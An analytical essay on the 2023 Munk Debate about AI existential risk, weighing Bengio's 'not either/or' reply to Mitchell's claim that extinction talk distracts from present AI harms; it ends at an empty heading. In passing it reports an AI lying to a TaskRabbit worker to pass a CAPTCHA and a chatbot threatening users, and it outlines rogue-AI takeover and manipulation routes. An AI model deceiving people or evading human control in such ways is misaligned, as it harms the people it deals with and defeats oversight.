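# The "Not Either/Or" Reply to the Distraction Objection at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI

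## The record of the debate: the charge and the answers given on stage

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence (AI) took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued that it does not. Mitchell raised the distraction objection, the claim that talk of existential risk from AI takes attention, money or political effort away from AI's present harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and concentration of power.

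Bengio gave his fullest answer in writing, in the months after the debate. He argued that society can and should address both present harms and catastrophic risks, because they share causes and remedies. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or the collapse of democracy, whether or not humanity survives it. The published accounts of the debate contain only the beginnings of this "not either/or" reply.

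The speakers met while governments were deciding what to do about AI. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology experts, including Bengio, had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT. Canada's government was preparing a law that would ban "reckless and malicious" uses of AI and create a commissioner to oversee the field, according to the Canadian Press report in infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*. The attention at stake therefore included that of legislators considering a bill.

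### The event and the vote

A Canadian charitable foundation has run the Munk Debates, a twice-yearly series on major policy questions, since 2008. Rudyard Griffiths, who founded the series with the mining executive Peter Munk, moderated the 2023 debate on AI at Roy Thomson Hall. The motion read, "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat."

Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Tegmark was a physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. He had led the call for a pause with Elon Musk, according to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On the other side, LeCun was vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Mitchell was a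 professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and the author of a popular book on AI. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton.

Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by a short rebuttal. There were then about 40 minutes of open discussion and a final statement from each speaker. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) gives this outline ("x-risk" means existential risk). Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark and called his summary heavily biased, but he judged the moderation fair.

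Griffiths defined an existential risk as either the end of human civilization or a setback so severe that civilization can never return to its earlier course. He gave this definition in interviews that he recorded with all four speakers before the debate and that The Hub, a Canadian news site, published afterwards. It resembles the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen "a high bar". Under this definition, an AI disaster that killed millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilization recovered. Mitchell could therefore accept that AI does serious damage and still oppose the motion. In her interview, she said that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of these dangers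 was existential.

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but the organisers' final count was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points and a win for Mitchell and LeCun. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives their gain as four points, and rounding probably explains the difference.

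These numbers are weak evidence about the arguments. An article that Munk Debates (2023) promoted a few days later reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a net shift of three points is possible even if many people changed sides in both directions. It is also possible that nobody changed their opinion, since the number of people who answered the email is unknown. If 500 randomly chosen members of the audience had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points either way, and people who answer such an email are not a random sample. Von Wendt also counted a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, but this is no firmer evidence. The audience voted only on the motion, so it is impossible to tell from the result whether the distraction objection persuaded anyone.

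### Mitchell's charge

Mitchell argued in her opening statement, and again in her closing one, that taking existential risk from AI seriously takes attention away from the real, short-term risks. Von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions lists this as Mitchell's main reason against taking existential risk seriously. The harms she named were mainly disinformation and bias.

The argument has two premises. The first is that public attention is limited, so concern about extinction comes at the expense of something else. The second is that the danger of extinction is too remote to deserve a share of that attention. Mitchell defended the second premise at length. She argued that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, would not arrive in the foreseeable future. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes her as saying on stage that it was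 possible to acknowledge "the incredible advances in AI" without moving on to "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". She also did not believe that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and yet lack a common-sense understanding of them, and she argued that nobody would give such a machine unchecked autonomy and resources.

Mitchell also thought that claims about existential risk mislead the public about current systems. In her interview with The Hub, she gave the example of a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and then lied to the worker. By Mitchell's account, a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested using the odd-jobs service TaskRabbit and typed everything in, and the model could not access the web. She added that it was "great marketing"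 for a company to say that its system was powerful enough to destroy humanity.

Mitchell's remaining worry was that fear could deprive people of the benefits of AI. The evidence for how she put this on stage is weaker, because it comes from Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording that often leaves speakers unnamed. According to a passage that falls within her opening statement, unfounded speculation about the dangers of vaccines has led to calls for severe restrictions or a halt, with harmful consequences, and unfounded speculation about AI could likewise hold back its uses in science, healthcare and education.

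The vaccine comparison is about excessive regulation, not distraction. A government with enough time and money for every problem could still ban a useful product out of groundless fear. The reply that society can work on present harms and catastrophic risks together does not answer this worry. To answer it, Bengio and Tegmark had to show that the fear has some basis.

The comparison also assumes part of what the speakers disagreed about. Researchers can test a vaccine before public use and then follow the people who receive it, but they cannot run such a trial on a superhuman AI that does not exist. Tegmark drew the opposite lesson from medicine. In his interview before the debate, he praised the rule that a company must convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it, credited that rule with helping biotechnology thrive, and called AI a "total wild west" by contrast.

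In her closing statement, Mitchell cited Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, who had recently left Google and begun to warn about superintelligent AI. Hinton had responded to concerns about misinformation and bias by ranking them below the prospect of AI surpassing human intelligence and taking over. Mitchell took this as proof that talk of existential risk leads people to play down real harms. Video Highlight is again the only source for this passage and does not name the speaker, but there is little doubt that it was Mitchell, because the passage comes just after the words about "unfounded speculations" that the LessWrong post attributes to her.

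Hinton's remark shows that a leading scientist put present harms second, but not that he ignored them. When asked about the risks of AI in an interview with PBS, the American public broadcaster, he began with fake news, the encouragement of polarization and people losing their jobs (*Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*). The distraction objection asserts that newspapers, funders or parliaments have moved their attention, and the order in which one man ranks his worries cannot establish that.

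### LeCun's different case

The written accounts credit the charge to Mitchell, not LeCun. LeCun's main point, as he told Griffiths before the debate, was that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like turbojet safety. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one, and he thought nobody had yet invented AI that could reach human-level intelligence. He said engineers would build such systems gradually, starting with ones much less intelligent than people, and would stop if they could not make them safe. On stage he predicted that AI would bring "a renaissance", and argued that the many people with good intentions would have more powerful AI than the few with bad intentions.

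LeCun did see harm in worrying about existential risk, but von Wendt describes that harm as stifled innovation and lost benefits. This is closer to Mitchell's vaccine comparison than to her complaint about attention. The two also disagreed about the future of AI. LeCun expected superhuman AI to be possible once researchers had found some missing elements, and he considered the risk of extinction comparable to that of an asteroid strike.

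LeCun's view of present harms fits the distraction objection poorly, because the objection has force only if those harms are serious and get too little attention. He told The Hub that social media companies made massive use of AI to take down terrorist propaganda, hate speech and violent content, and that in this area AI was "the solution, it's not the problem". His employer ran some of the largest social networks. In the same interview he described Bengio as more concerned about "more immediate threats" than about an intelligent system taking over the world. LeCun did not spell out which threats he meant, but the description does not suggest that talk of extinction had distracted Bengio from everything else.

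One commenter on von Wendt's post confused Melanie Mitchell with the AI ethics researcher Meg Mitchell, then discovered that the video under discussion showed Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru instead. Bender and Gebru are well known for their work on the harms of existing systems, while Melanie Mitchell came to a similar charge through her research on what machines can and cannot understand.

### What Bengio and Tegmark answered

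Bengio and Tegmark spent much of the debate defending the motion itself. Tegmark said they were "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent". He pointed out that an AI able to do years of research in hours could design more powerful bioweapons or improve itself. Bengio turned LeCun's engineering argument against him by saying that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe there is a problem to solve. LeCun had made this reply easier by telling Griffiths that current chatbots were "intrinsically unsafe" and that his own safer design did not yet exist.

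These answers address the distraction objection only indirectly, because they dispute the premise that the danger is too remote to deserve attention, but not the premise that attention to one problem comes at the expense of another. Bengio took a similar line in his interview. He said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparation takes time, and decades of warnings about climate change had produced little action. Some reports made his estimates sound firmer than they were. Von Wendt at first listed him as putting existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct this, saying that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

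Bengio came closest to the "not either/or" reply when he said, in a Canadian Press paraphrase carried by infonews.ca, that humanity needs to take care of all the potential downsides of AI and should move towards regulation. His reason was that people have weaknesses. Many believe conspiracy theories, he said, and some will act strangely and do things that "can be very harmful". Conspiracy theories belong to the problem of disinformation, one of Mitchell's examples of a present harm. Bengio treated the same human weakness as a source of danger once powerful AI is widely available. His remark hints at a shared cause, but in the reported words he did not develop the idea or address it to Mitchell.

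Tegmark's views also supported the reply. Before the debate, he described three ways AI could wipe out humanity: an AI might pursue a goal at odds with human interests, a malicious person might use AI to kill, or people might hand over so many jobs and decisions to machines that they lost control of their future. He told The Hub that the last of these was already under way, as people delegated more and more decisions to machines. On that view, a present trend and an existential risk are stages of one process. His proposal to make companies prove that a system is safe before they sell it could also reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks, provided the regulator tested for discrimination as well as loss of control.

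At least one viewer, commenting on von Wendt's post, thought the pair had failed to answer the charge. The viewer wrote that Mitchell's repeated claim about distraction had given them an opportunity to explain why it was wrong. The claim sounds like common sense to an audience, the viewer added, which made it damaging to leave unanswered. Another commenter, who had not watched the debate, suggested agreeing with Mitchell about short-term harms and then adding that larger AIs would bring larger problems.

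Neither the Canadian Press nor the forum posts quote Bengio saying "either/or" during the debate. The phrase appears in a set of questions and answers about catastrophic AI risks that he published two days later, on 24 June 2023.

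## The written argument: shared causes and shared remedies

Bengio wrote the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* as an imagined conversation in which someone who worries about superhuman AI answers questions from someone who sees no need to. In question 16, the skeptic raises the distraction objection and adds that emphasis on existential risk also draws attention away from marginalized people who speak about injustices linked to AI. Bengio called this "a very important point" and said that he and others had campaigned for years on AI's social effects, including through the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI.

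His answer makes four claims:

- Nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks.
- Alarm about extinction speeds up regulation that also helps with present harms.
- Both problems call for the same apparatus of oversight, audits and tests.
- Both arise because the goals of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, do not match society's needs.

Bengio put all four in a single paragraph, but they need different evidence, and some could be false while the others are true.

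### What each claim needs

Bengio compared AI to climate change to argue that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future harms. Climate change already causes droughts, but that is no reason to ignore future sea level rise. The comparison shows that present harms do not make future ones unimportant, but it does not show that there is enough money to address both. Cutting emissions helps against both drought and flooding, while irrigation and sea walls compete for the same budget.

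The claim also holds only if the danger from superhuman AI is real enough to deserve some attention. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) accepts that there would be a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere if existential risk from AI were only a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it. Society may also fail to attend to both problems even if it can. Mitchell's charge was about how talk of extinction affects public attention, so the possibility of attending to both does not refute it.

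Bengio's claim about regulation does address the charge directly. He wrote that media attention to existential risk was accelerating political discussion of AI governance, and that this was helping with current harms "more than any other previous attempt". His evidence was recent declarations by Joe Biden, then US president, and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister. These declarations were not laws, and in June 2023 it was too early to know what they would lead to.

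Häggström explains that this claim depends on how much total attention goes to AI safety, the field concerned mainly with existential risk, and AI ethics, the field concerned mainly with present harms. If the total is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever attention AI safety gains. If alarm about extinction makes the total grow by more than AI safety gains, AI ethics gains too. Häggström considers whether this happens an empirical question, and researchers have since tried to measure the effect. Bengio was talking about regulation, so his claim also requires that the new rules cover present harms. Alarm about extinction could produce a law that requires licenses only for the largest models and does nothing about a biased hiring program.

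The claim about shared infrastructure is more practical. Bengio saw "a great overlap" between the infrastructure needed to counter unfair AI and that needed to counter catastrophically dangerous AI. Elsewhere in the FAQ he listed monitoring, capability evaluation, licensing, reporting requirements and auditing as policies that suit any dangerous technology. He also proposed a ban on counterfeiting human identities, labels on machine-generated content and in-person registration for some internet accounts. These measures would protect democracy from disinformation now, and he thought they would also reduce existential risk, because authoritarian governments lack the checks that prevent disastrous decisions.

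This claim could be true even if the two problems had unrelated causes, just as a factory inspector can look for fire hazards and poisonous fumes on the same visit. The claim could also be false if the problems shared a cause, since one cause may produce problems that need quite different treatment.

Bengio's claim about causes relies on a broad idea of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers and society intend. He counted both discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies as alignment failures. In his answer to question 9, he added that a slight mismatch between what people want and what a system pursues is likely to do more damage as the system becomes more powerful.

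Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023) developed this argument more fully in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for *Time* magazine. Both had helped collect signatures for a May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One root cause they identified is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They gave the example of an American healthcare algorithm that was meant to allocate care according to need but used the cost of past care as a proxy. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another root cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed to release its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of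 families of fraud.

The health example supports Bengio's argument well, because the designers specified the wrong goal and the system pursued it. Other cases fit less easily. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that discriminates, and a model that explains to a terrorist how to make a weapon is obeying its user. Bengio can include such cases because he also counts the goals of corporations, but "misalignment" then covers almost any conflict between private aims and the public interest. A technique that made AI obey its developer perfectly would not resolve the conflicts in which the developer's own aims are unfair.

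*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a different connection, which is that many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. For example, damage to democratic processes could become so severe that people permanently lose political power. This is convincing for threats to democracy but much less so for an engineered pandemic, which is not a larger version of any harm on Mitchell's list.

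### From the FAQ to *Science*

In October 2023, Bengio and 23 co-authors, including Hinton, restated the reply in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wrote that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms were already evident, and that society must both address ongoing harms and anticipate new ones. They said this was "not a question of either/or" because present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions".

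The restatement is more careful than the original because it allows for exceptions with the word "often" and omits the claim that alarm about extinction was already speeding up regulation. The authors said only that investment in governance and AI safety would bring benefits "on multiple fronts". The passage cites the essay by Brauner and Chan for the shared mechanisms and a one-page document from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, for the benefits. Both sources are arguments rather than studies, and Brauner was also an author of the paper.

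The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023) takes three measures that others had proposed against present harms and explains how each would also make advanced AI safer:

- Legal liability would help people harmed by bias or misinformation to obtain redress, and would give developers a reason to put safety first.
- Regulation of training data would help to combat bias, and might stop a system from learning the wrong goal.
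- A human with the power to override an AI system could correct a discriminatory decision, or shut down a hazardous system before it did damage.

The document also supports data rules because they could slow the development of more capable AI. A campaigner who cares only about bias has no particular reason to want that slowdown, so even a shared remedy can serve an aim that only one side holds.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published a revised paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* on 20 May 2024. The "either/or" passage is unchanged in the authors' version, although the new title emphasizes extreme risks. They also added a research goal from the ethics side, which was to find methods to reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect. In both the original and the revised paper, they asked large technology companies and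 public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That would greatly increase the total, and nobody has to choose between the two if the total grows, but they did not say how to divide the money.

### Bengio's later statements

Bengio returned to the objection in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He answered that in a democracy many discussions go on at once, and that it is unusual to ask people to stop talking about climate change for the sake of the debate on child labour. Unlike drought and rising seas, climate change and child labour do not have a common cause, so this comparison supports only the claim that nobody has to choose between topics. He conceded that if his critics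 had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, he would understand their worry about adding noise to the public debate.

In 2024, Bengio added a political argument. He wrote that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want government to protect the public, and that both face opposition from the technology lobby, which had weakened or blocked laws in many countries. Infighting between the two groups, he argued, greatly reduces the chance of public oversight. This argument for an alliance works only as long as the two groups want compatible laws. They might agree that AI needs a regulator and still disagree about whether it should first regulate hiring software or the largest models.

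Over time, Bengio moved some harms from the category of present problems to that of catastrophic risks. In the FAQ, he listed the concentration of power among the problems AI was already causing or worsening. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (December 2025), he named it as one of three categories of catastrophic risk, along with destructive chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AI. He had also told Fortune (2025) that destroying democracies would be catastrophic, though less radical than extinction. In 2026 he was still warning about harm to children and democracy alongside the danger of deceptive AI, and he wanted developers to show governments that their systems were safe before releasing them.

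For power and democracy, present harm and catastrophic risk differ mostly in degree, which strengthens the reply. Mitchell named both disinformation and discrimination, but the argument applies less well to discrimination because it has no obvious place among the three categories of 2025.

### When present harms feed larger dangers

A year before the debate, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made a stronger causal claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They proposed that present AI can itself raise existential risk by making other dangers worse. The term "existential risk factor", which they borrowed from the philosopher Toby Ord, means something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it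 could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

Their first mechanisms involve power. Rivalry between states over AI could become an arms race, in which governments neglect safety and the chance of a nuclear first strike rises. AI also makes cyberattacks easier, which adds to the tension. Very large technology companies can resist regulation and lobby against it, which makes governments worse at dealing with any serious threat. AI surveillance gives the state more power over its citizens and could help a repressive regime last indefinitely. A permanent, global regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

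The other main mechanism is the spread of information online. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see on social media, promote content that provokes strong emotions because it keeps people engaged. This contributes to polarization and false beliefs. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when misinformation about the virus and vaccines spread widely online. In a deadlier pandemic, the distrust that such misinformation creates could undermine quarantine and vaccination. Distrust could also prevent agreement on climate policy.

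If this is right, work against disinformation or mass surveillance already reduces existential risk, even if superhuman AI never arrives. However, the evidence is much better for the beginning of each causal chain than for the end. For example, misinformation about vaccines is well documented, but there is no evidence that it could turn a pandemic into an existential catastrophe. The authors called their comparisons of the different pathways highly uncertain, and they left out most of the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so their paper does not establish AI's net effect on that risk. Their pathways do not include biased hiring or lending.

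One of their arguments even supports Mitchell's case. They warned that an AI arms race would divert attention and resources from other dangers, and cited concerns that COVID-19 had distracted governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Both this argument and the distraction objection depend on attention being limited.

Tegmark describes a more direct route through delegation. In his interview with The Hub, he explained why people would keep handing decisions to machines even if they disliked the result. Companies that did not replace workers, and eventually chief executives, with AI would lose to those that did. Armies without AI generals and countries without AI governments would lose in the same way. The Dutch tax scandal is a small example of this process. But Tegmark's final stage requires AI that is better than people at every job, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument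 requires only the systems that existed in 2022.

### One audit rule, two systems

Audits are the most common example of a shared remedy. Brauner and Chan noted that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and argued that they could also catch a system that evades human control or copies itself.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to test each system and let outside auditors examine it before release. One company has trained a program to rank job applicants using past decisions by managers who preferred men. Another has a general-purpose model that might be able to guide a user through making a biological weapon.

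| Step | Hiring tool | Model with weapons knowledge | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the system and its training data | Shows which past decisions it learned from | Shows whether it learned from hazardous research | Both |
| Give outside auditors full access | They can submit test applications and examine the ranking | They can retrain the model to see what it does without safeguards | Both |
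| Require the developer to justify release, with a regulator able to refuse | Blocks an unfair tool | Blocks a dangerous model | Both |
| Report incidents and protect whistleblowers | Reveals bias that the tests missed | Reveals misuse that the tests missed | Both |
| Compare results for men and women | The central test | Irrelevant to weapons | Hiring tool only |
| Let rejected applicants challenge the decision | Corrects individual cases | No equivalent | Hiring tool only |
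| Have biologists try to obtain weapon instructions | Irrelevant to bias | The central test | Weapons model only |
| Protect the model's files against theft | Little effect on bias | Keeps the model from attackers | Weapons model only |

The shared steps give someone the right to look inside a system and the power to stop its release. They are valuable, and companies have the most reason to resist them. But the two risks require different tests. Bias shows up as a pattern across thousands of applicants, while a single successful attempt to build a weapon could be a disaster. Bengio and colleagues warned that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. An auditor could therefore test the hiring tool well without learning anything about how to test the other model.

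The two purposes conflict over how much the auditors should publish. Rejected applicants benefit if the auditors publish everything they found, but a full account of how biologists obtained weapon instructions would help the next attacker.

Whether the audit is a shared remedy also depends on which systems the law covers. Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful models and few bureaucratic hurdles for small, predictable ones. But a small, predictable hiring program can still be unfair. If the law exempts it, the audit is no longer a shared remedy, even if it works well for the largest models.

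The overlap can also support the opposite argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends refocusing on present concerns, partly because this would help counter longer-term existential risks. The upper half of the table supports that view to some extent. An agency set up to police discrimination would already have inspectors and legal powers when a dangerous model appeared, though it would still need the biologists.

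Research on the two problems is divided in a similar way. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Both fields work on audits, risk assessment, methods for teaching human values to AI, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Almost all the work on ways for people to contest automated decisions is in ethics, while almost all the work on hidden "backdoor" attacks on models is in safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to judge how far each paper engaged with the other field, partly checked its work by hand, and found little or no engagement in 95.4% of cases. Most of these are probably specialist papers with no reason to discuss the other field, so the figure does not indicate hostility.

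Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. An agency that had to audit both the hiring tool and the weapons model would find few people who had worked on both kinds of test.

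## The skeptics' counter-replies and the answers to them

Skeptics can accept that one audit law would help with both a biased hiring tool and a model that can provide information about weapons, and still object to talk of extinction. They have argued that other work on the two problems competes for money and attention, and that fixing present harms would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. They have also argued that some measures against catastrophe make present harms worse, and that alarm about extinction benefits the companies building AI.

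### Scarce money and attention

The Noema essay gives the most detailed argument from scarcity. Three of its four authors, including the neuroscientist Blake Richards, were members of Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and the fourth was a vice-president at Google. They wrote that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year and that academics cannot consider every risk at once. They also anticipated the "not either/or" reply, and answered that attention is limited as well as money. People take cues from one another about what to focus on, they argued, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject.

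Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, replied to Mitchell in *Munk AI debate*, a post he wrote soon after the event. He argued that, by her logic, "everything distracts from everything": climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity distracts from the attack on the US Capitol. He also thought the objection assumed that the motion was false instead of arguing against it. In his view, if AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as he believed, it deserves attention even at the expense of other serious problems. If the chance is "1-in-a-gazillion", nobody should spend time on it, whether or not it is a distraction.

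A commenter on the post objected that setting priorities is "super important", and that a government would deserve criticism if it spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting much cheaper ways of doing good. Byrnes agreed that priorities matter but doubted that Mitchell was really trying to rank causes. The commenter had a point, whatever Mitchell intended. Climate change and obesity seldom compete directly, but two kinds of AI risk often compete for the attention of the same reporters, legislators and funders. That overlap also creates more chances for work on one risk to help with the other.

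Byrnes's argument about the size of the risk is stronger, but people who agreed on the probability could still disagree about how much to spend, because that also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk and how much doing so would cost.

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* took a position close to Mitchell's, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) criticised the editorial that July, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) developed the criticism into a general principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price is a philosopher and a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not neutral.

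Price used commercial aviation to show how low the acceptable risk should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit for the risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Even at that rate, the expected number of deaths in a population of eight billion would be 800. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside must therefore be extremely confident that it is tiny, and Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so confident.

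Price's principle helps to decide whether a danger deserves serious attention, but not how many people should work on it. In *Noema*, Richards and his co-authors had already conceded that extinction by a superintelligent AI was "not an impossibility" and that some research on it should continue. They objected to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, the argument for doing so resembled Pascal's wager, in which hell is so infinitely bad that it outweighs every other consideration, however improbable it may be. In reply to a similar objection, Price said that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But Mitchell, Richards and his co-authors dispute those probabilities.

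The *Noema* essay also compared AI to an asteroid strike, on which society spends relatively little because it is so unlikely. In the comments on his post, Byrnes cited an estimate that the chance of extinction by an asteroid or comet is about one in a million per century. The comparison supports low spending on AI risk only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is similarly small.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but considers it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general. It thus gives existential risk lower priority without treating it as a distraction.

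### How much competition overlap removes

An example with invented numbers shows how far shared remedies can relieve the pressure on a budget. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, but needs 70 to deal properly with present harms and 70 for catastrophic risks. Some jobs, such as registering systems and handling incident reports, count towards both, so it needs 140 staff minus the number in shared jobs.

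| Staff in shared jobs | Staff for present harms only | Staff for catastrophic risks only | Total needed | Result with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 140 | 40 short |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 120 | 20 short |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | Exactly enough |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 to spare |

With 40 shared jobs, Bengio is right that nobody has to choose. With 20, the regulator must leave 20 specialist posts empty. If a minister worried about extinction leaves all 20 vacancies on the present-harms side, that side will have 50 of the 70 people it needs. Mitchell's charge would then be correct, even though a fifth of the staff did work that served both purposes.

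The amount of overlap can change with the law. Suppose the regulator has 40 shared jobs, and parliament then exempts small systems, so that half of those 40 people no longer work on hiring tools. The regulator is now 20 people short. Alarm about extinction could still help with present harms if it led to a budget for 20 more posts. But more overlap may not be enough if the work grows. If each side needed 90 people, the regulator would be 20 short even with 60 shared jobs.

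### A quarrel about status

Byrnes came to think that most of these disputes were not about money and staff. In the comments on his first post, he suggested that supporting a cause also raises the status of the people associated with it, and that groups gain status at one another's expense. He developed this view in September 2023, arguing that nobody complains that concern about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people usually campaign against both. But an American on the left might well call a war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because the supporters of the two policies are usually political opponents.

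On this account, when existential risk is in the news, the best-known people warning about it gain authority on every question about AI, and their critics lose it. This could explain why groups that want many of the same audits argue so bitterly. But the distraction objection could still be true, because a shift in status may be one way distraction happens. If ministers start consulting people who study rogue AI instead of people who study discrimination, the second group has lost the ministers' attention. The skeptic in Bengio's FAQ had a similar worry when he mentioned marginalized voices.

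A reader of Byrnes's later argument thought it missed the view of someone who considers existential risk absurd. To that person, the right comparison is between police corruption and demonic possession, rather than between corruption and incompetence. The reader argued that if every interviewer asked a police reformer about demons, the reformer would have good reason to call the subject a distraction. Byrnes answered that the reformer might still welcome the public's anger at the police and try to redirect it. Both agreed that the reformer could do this while making clear that demons do not exist.

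*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that attention is sometimes limited, "especially in political contexts", but recommends assuming that any particular claim of distraction is false. This exception is large because Mitchell's charge matters most in politics.

### Whether fixing present harms would be enough

The *Noema* essay claimed that making existential risk a priority may reduce society's ability to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This seems inconsistent with its argument from scarcity, because if attention is finite, attention to hiring tools must also come at the expense of attention to rogue AI. The claim makes sense only if work on present harms already does most of what is necessary to prevent extinction.

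They believed this because a rogue AI would have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. To do without humans, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments should refuse to give even to an unintelligent machine. If it tried to manipulate people into helping it, the best defence would be education and tools that detect deception, which already work against human scammers. They concluded that by attending to what is probable, society "may very well prevent the improbable".

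Some of this is persuasive. Keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command protects against both incompetent and highly capable systems, and people who have learned to distrust phone voices that might be fake will be harder for any machine to deceive.

But several dangers would remain. For example, someone could use a model to make a biological weapon, and guarding against that takes its own tests and security staff. The *Noema* essay accepted that misuse of AI could cause mass death, but the checkpoint it described for biological weapons concerned governments building autonomous weapons systems, not individuals.

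Another is a sudden improvement in AI. In answer to question 7 of the FAQ, Bengio wrote that he was most concerned about someone finding a better algorithm and scaling it up with existing computing power. This could produce a system far more intelligent than any other, without any prior change in factories or supply chains. A checkpoint is useful only if people notice that they have reached it, and in answer to question 15, Bengio added that gains in power may be hard to perceive and that software is easy to copy.

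The essay also considers extinction more closely than other existential catastrophes. It argues that a superintelligent AI would preserve humanity because it would depend on human workers for energy and chips. That dependence would give the AI a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them free. A future in which people survived only to maintain machines would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition Griffiths used for the debate.

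The checkpoints could still be useful, but someone has to watch them. Byrnes made a related point that an outside observer may conclude that fires seldom spread through cities, but the observer can relax partly because the fire chief thinks about the danger constantly. In the staffing example, the people watching the checkpoints would be among those who work only on catastrophic risks, so there would have to be at least a few such people.

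### Remedies that conflict

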